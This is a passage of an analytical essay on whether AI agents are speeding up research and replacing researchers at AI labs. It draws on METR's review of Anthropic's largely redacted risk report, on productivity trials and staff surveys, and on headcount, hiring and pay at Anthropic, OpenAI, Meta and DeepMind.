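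Even if METR is right about the speedup, it may come mainly from researchers who use AI for parts of their work, rather than from agents that replace them. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

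Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge how far research labour can make up for scarce compute. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

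Two other details affect how reliable METR's assessment is. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety work and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR disclosed both facts, and also that criticising redactions could cost it future access.

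In its August risk report, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models in July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

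The result surprised some specialists. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. The evidence for the exact figure is incomplete, but people who doubted that agents could do much for research should probably still change their minds somewhat.

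### Trials and surveys of productivity

METR's assessment covers a whole company, where many things changed at once. A controlled trial can isolate the effect of AI by randomly assigning people or tasks to different tools. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The AI models in that trial are now old, but the gap between what people believed and what happened is still a reason to be careful with surveys.

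Surveys at Anthropic have given high estimates. *wunan's shortform* quotes a system card, the document Anthropic publishes with a new model, in which heavy AI users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. A few large gains can raise the mean well above the median. If five people report gains of 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 2.5x and 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.2x. wunan suspects that even the median was too high, citing the METR trial.

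Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos made them 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a strict definition of this gain, under which Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research thinks Claude was very unlikely to be worth that much. An engineer who writes code four times as fast but spends as long as before in meetings could honestly report a fourfold gain, but the gain would be much smaller under this definition.

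METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them, and pointed to earlier research showing that people struggle to estimate their own gains accurately.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | 19% slower | Experienced developers with and without AI tools |
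| METR's 2026 pilot | 1.8 times as fast | Researchers with Claude Fable 5 and with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Survey quoted by wunan | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times | Heavy users' own estimates, with and without AI |
| Survey discussed by Redwood Research | 4 times | Anthropic staff's own estimates for Claude Mythos |
| Anthropic's code count, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Lines per engineer per day, against earlier years |
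| METR's assessment of Anthropic | 1.9 times as fast | Growth in benchmark scores before and after October 2025 |

The trials and METR's assessment give lower figures than the surveys and code counts, but they measure different things. The 2026 pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger than 1.8. Benchmark progress depends on experiments as well as labour, so it should rise by less than staff productivity.

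The formula used earlier to divide compute suggests how large this difference could be. To make research 1.6 times as fast, agents would have to raise a lab's effective labour almost fivefold if labour has a weight of 0.3 in research, or 2.6-fold if it has a weight of 0.5. A fourfold gain for staff would therefore be compatible with METR's result, though it is probably too high. Agents may also have improved the choice of experiments, in which case the gain in labour could be much smaller.

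No trial has yet measured how much research a team of a given size can do with and without current agents, which is the most important measure for judging whether agents can replace researchers. Such a trial would be hard to run because few researchers would agree to work without AI for months, and a lab competing with others would lose a lot by asking them to.

### Headcount and hiring at the labs

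Anthropic's workforce grew about 2.7-fold a year between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so agents haven't replaced its staff overall. OpenAI's headcount for 2026 isn't public, but its stock compensation has risen steeply, which would be unlikely if its workforce were shrinking.

Agents can greatly reduce hiring at a lab even while its headcount grows. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers and its workload grows by 50%. Without agents, it would need 150 engineers. If agents raise each engineer's output by 25%, it needs only 120. The lab's accounts would show the 20 people it hired but not the 30 it avoided hiring.

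To find out whether Claude has reduced Anthropic's hiring, we would have to know how many people the company would have hired without it. Anthropic's spending on compute grew about fourfold a year, faster than its workforce, so compute per employee has increased. This could be because agents are doing work that new staff would have done, or because the company wanted more experiments and larger training runs. Hiring may also have been limited by how quickly Anthropic could recruit and train good people.

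The mix of staff could change even while the total grows. Anthropic's total includes sales, legal and support staff, and it needs more of them as it gains customers, so the number of researchers may have grown more slowly than the total. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI regularly publishes how many researchers it hires at each level of experience.

Meta is the clearest case of cuts. It eliminated about 8,000 jobs and avoided further hiring by dropping 6,000 open positions, but agents may have had little to do with it, since Meta was also looking for savings to offset its other investments. A company can move money from salaries to chips even if the chips don't do the work of the people who left. Meta had also offered enormous pay packages to a few top researchers. The example of senior and junior researchers predicts high pay for a few people and fewer jobs for others, but competition for talent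 and ordinary cost-cutting could produce the same pattern.

Google DeepMind is harder to assess from headcount because its parent company, Alphabet, publishes a figure for the whole group, including advertising, search and cloud computing. A change of a few hundred researchers would barely show in that total.

Evidence about entry-level jobs at the labs is especially thin. OpenAI was still offering a software engineering internship in 2026, the year it announced its automated intern. It therefore still wanted some junior people, though it may have wanted fewer than before. A lab may also hire interns mainly to find future researchers, and it would then still have a reason to hire them even if an agent could do their work.

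Outside the labs, demand for software engineers doesn't seem to have collapsed. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that adverts for software engineering jobs on the job site Indeed are rising, and that employment statistics in Britain and the United States show little sign of an effect from AI. The adverts cover all levels of experience, so the total could rise while junior jobs become scarcer. It also measures vacancies rather than hires.

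If agents could already do most of what researchers do, a lab could refuse to pay a researcher much more than an agent costs, and researchers' pay would fall. Labs were still paying researchers very high sums in 2026, which fits the view that agents have so far raised the value of people's work. But recorded pay includes stock from earlier years, so a fall in researchers' value would take time to show up in those figures.

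Becker, one of the experts Coast FM quotes, expects people inside the labs to keep doing real work for anywhere from one year to many, although the work will change. He also warns that economic statistics lag by some months, while much of the progress in software engineering is very recent. Most people on Anthropic's payroll in September 2026 probably accepted their jobs well before Claude led a quarter of the company's research, so any effect on hiring may not appear until the 2027 figures.
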